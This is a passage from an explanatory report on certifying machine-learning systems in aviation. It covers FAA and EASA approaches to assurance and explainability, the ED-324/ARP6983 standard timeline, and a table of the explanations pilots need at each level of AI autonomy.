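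In one method the FAA is exploring with NASA, a developer argues for three properties. "Intent" means that the engineers have specified the right behaviour, "correctness" that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and "innocuity" that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Tests can show that a detector finds vans, but they are less effective at showing that it won't also react to a billboard. Developers would therefore still have to answer the question that explanations are meant to answer, though they could do so in other ways. The agency also proposed an industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes, where that would be adequate.

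Developers on both sides of the Atlantic are waiting for a common standard for developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning. A joint committee formed in 2019 is writing it. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the American-based SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. That month, slides in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. By June 2026 the target had moved to December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. EUROCAE also plans a companion report on human factors for the end of 2026, and further reports covering supporting information and reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

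EASA asks for explanations but acknowledges in Issue 02 that learning assurance may not make a complex network's inner design transparent enough, and that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'". It therefore has a separate set of measures for the remaining risk. In its 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It adds that software tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. That applies to tools on the ground rather than equipment on board, but the reasoning is similar to the case for a runtime monitor, because a better independent check reduces the need to understand the software.

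### Which explanation is needed, and at which level

EASA is right to separate a message for a pilot from an analysis for an engineer. A rule that every system must be explainable would be too broad because it would treat the two the same. The table is based on EASA's view of what each AI level needs, with additions suggested by the evidence on timing, trust and alerts.

| AI level | Explanation needed during the flight |
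| --- | --- |
| 1A | No more than ordinary displays provide, plus a warning when the system is outside its design conditions |
| 1B | Reasons the pilot can check before acting, if there is time |
| 2A | What the system is doing, what prompted it and how to stop it, with the rest covered in training |
| 2B | The same, plus which tasks the system has and why it wants to change them |
| 3A | What caused the alert, what the system has already tried and which options remain |
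| 3B | Nothing for a pilot or supervisor, but controllers must know what the aircraft will do |

Operational explanations are most valuable at 1B, where the pilot decides and can reject the advice. They should give facts the pilot can verify, such as the closure notice or the outline of the van, because an unfaithful explanation does less harm when it is easy to check. At 2A, a long explanation may arrive too late to help. At 3A, an explanation reaches the supervisor only if the system raises an alert, so it cannot help with dangers the system misses.

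EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at every level, with the effort depending mainly on how much harm a failure could do. That seems right, even at level 3B, where no user needs an explanation. Nobody can correct a 3B system in flight, so engineers and certifiers have to find its faults beforehand, and its developers may need to explain more to them than they would for a system that a user can correct.

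However, explanation shouldn't be an absolute condition for approval. If a conventional monitor and an independent backup keep a network's errors from becoming dangerous, a regulator can reasonably accept a network that nobody fully understands. But a regulator should refuse approval if an error could destroy the aircraft and nothing else would catch it, however persuasive the explanation looks. Today's explanations aren't reliable enough to make up for the missing three billion hours of testing.

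Records for investigators should be compulsory at every level where the system can influence a flight. They take none of the pilot's time, can't mislead anyone in an emergency, and would let engineers use the findings from one accident to correct the whole fleet. Regulators should also ask for evidence that explanations are faithful. For the runway camera, a developer could use the explanation to predict which changes to an image will stop the system from detecting the van, make those changes, and report how often the predictions were right.
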